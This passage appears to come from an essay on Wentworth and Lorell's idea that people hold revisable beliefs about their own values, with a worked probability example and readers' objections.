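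### Beliefs about one's own values

People often talk as if they could be wrong about their values. They say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they spent years chasing a goal that was never really theirs. John Wentworth and David Lorell take this literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them in light of evidence, as they do other beliefs. The evidence is reward, in roughly Byrnes's sense of a positive or negative signal in the brain.

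In one example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then they learn that it consists of ant larvae, feel disgusted and think less of it. Later they reflect that people automatically recoil from eating insects, whatever their values. The disgust now has another explanation, so it is weaker evidence of this person's values, and their opinion of the dish partly recovers.

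The same reasoning could apply to Anna's unease about leaving a light on. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she values avoiding waste for its own sake and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that her parents' scolding left her with a conditioned reaction. Either would make her uneasy, and nothing else would.

| | Chance that she values avoiding waste for its own sake |
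|---|---|
| Before she notices any unease | 0.40 |
| After she feels uneasy | 0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57 |
| After she learns that she has the conditioned reaction | 0.40 |

Her unease counted as evidence only while she had no other explanation for it. She can therefore use reflection to look for other explanations, without having to observe her weights directly. But a person can also wrongly explain away a feeling that reflected something they cared about. The teenager in the hostile town, for example, could easily persuade himself that his attraction was just a phase.

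Readers of the proposal questioned whether such beliefs are about anything. One argued that someone who tries a new food and likes it has learned something about the food, and that it makes little sense to ask whether they had always liked it. Values can also simply change, as a teenager's do. Wentworth and Lorell accept that values can change, and claim only that people reason as if they had real values to discover. They leave open whether such values exist.

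Another reader pointed out that people can treat the same feeling as evidence of their values or as interference with them. Some would happily enter a machine that gave them a perfect imaginary life, as long as they forgot it was imaginary. Others find the thought horrifying, because they care about what really happens. Each can dismiss the other's reaction as a distortion, and the reader saw no evidence that could settle who was right. Wentworth replied that ordinary beliefs can have the same problem. In a simple model of a gas, even someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly uncertain of the temperature and have to rely a little on prior assumptions. With values, those assumptions might matter much more. Two people could then receive the same rewards all their lives, reflect on them equally carefully, and still disagree about whether to enter the machine.
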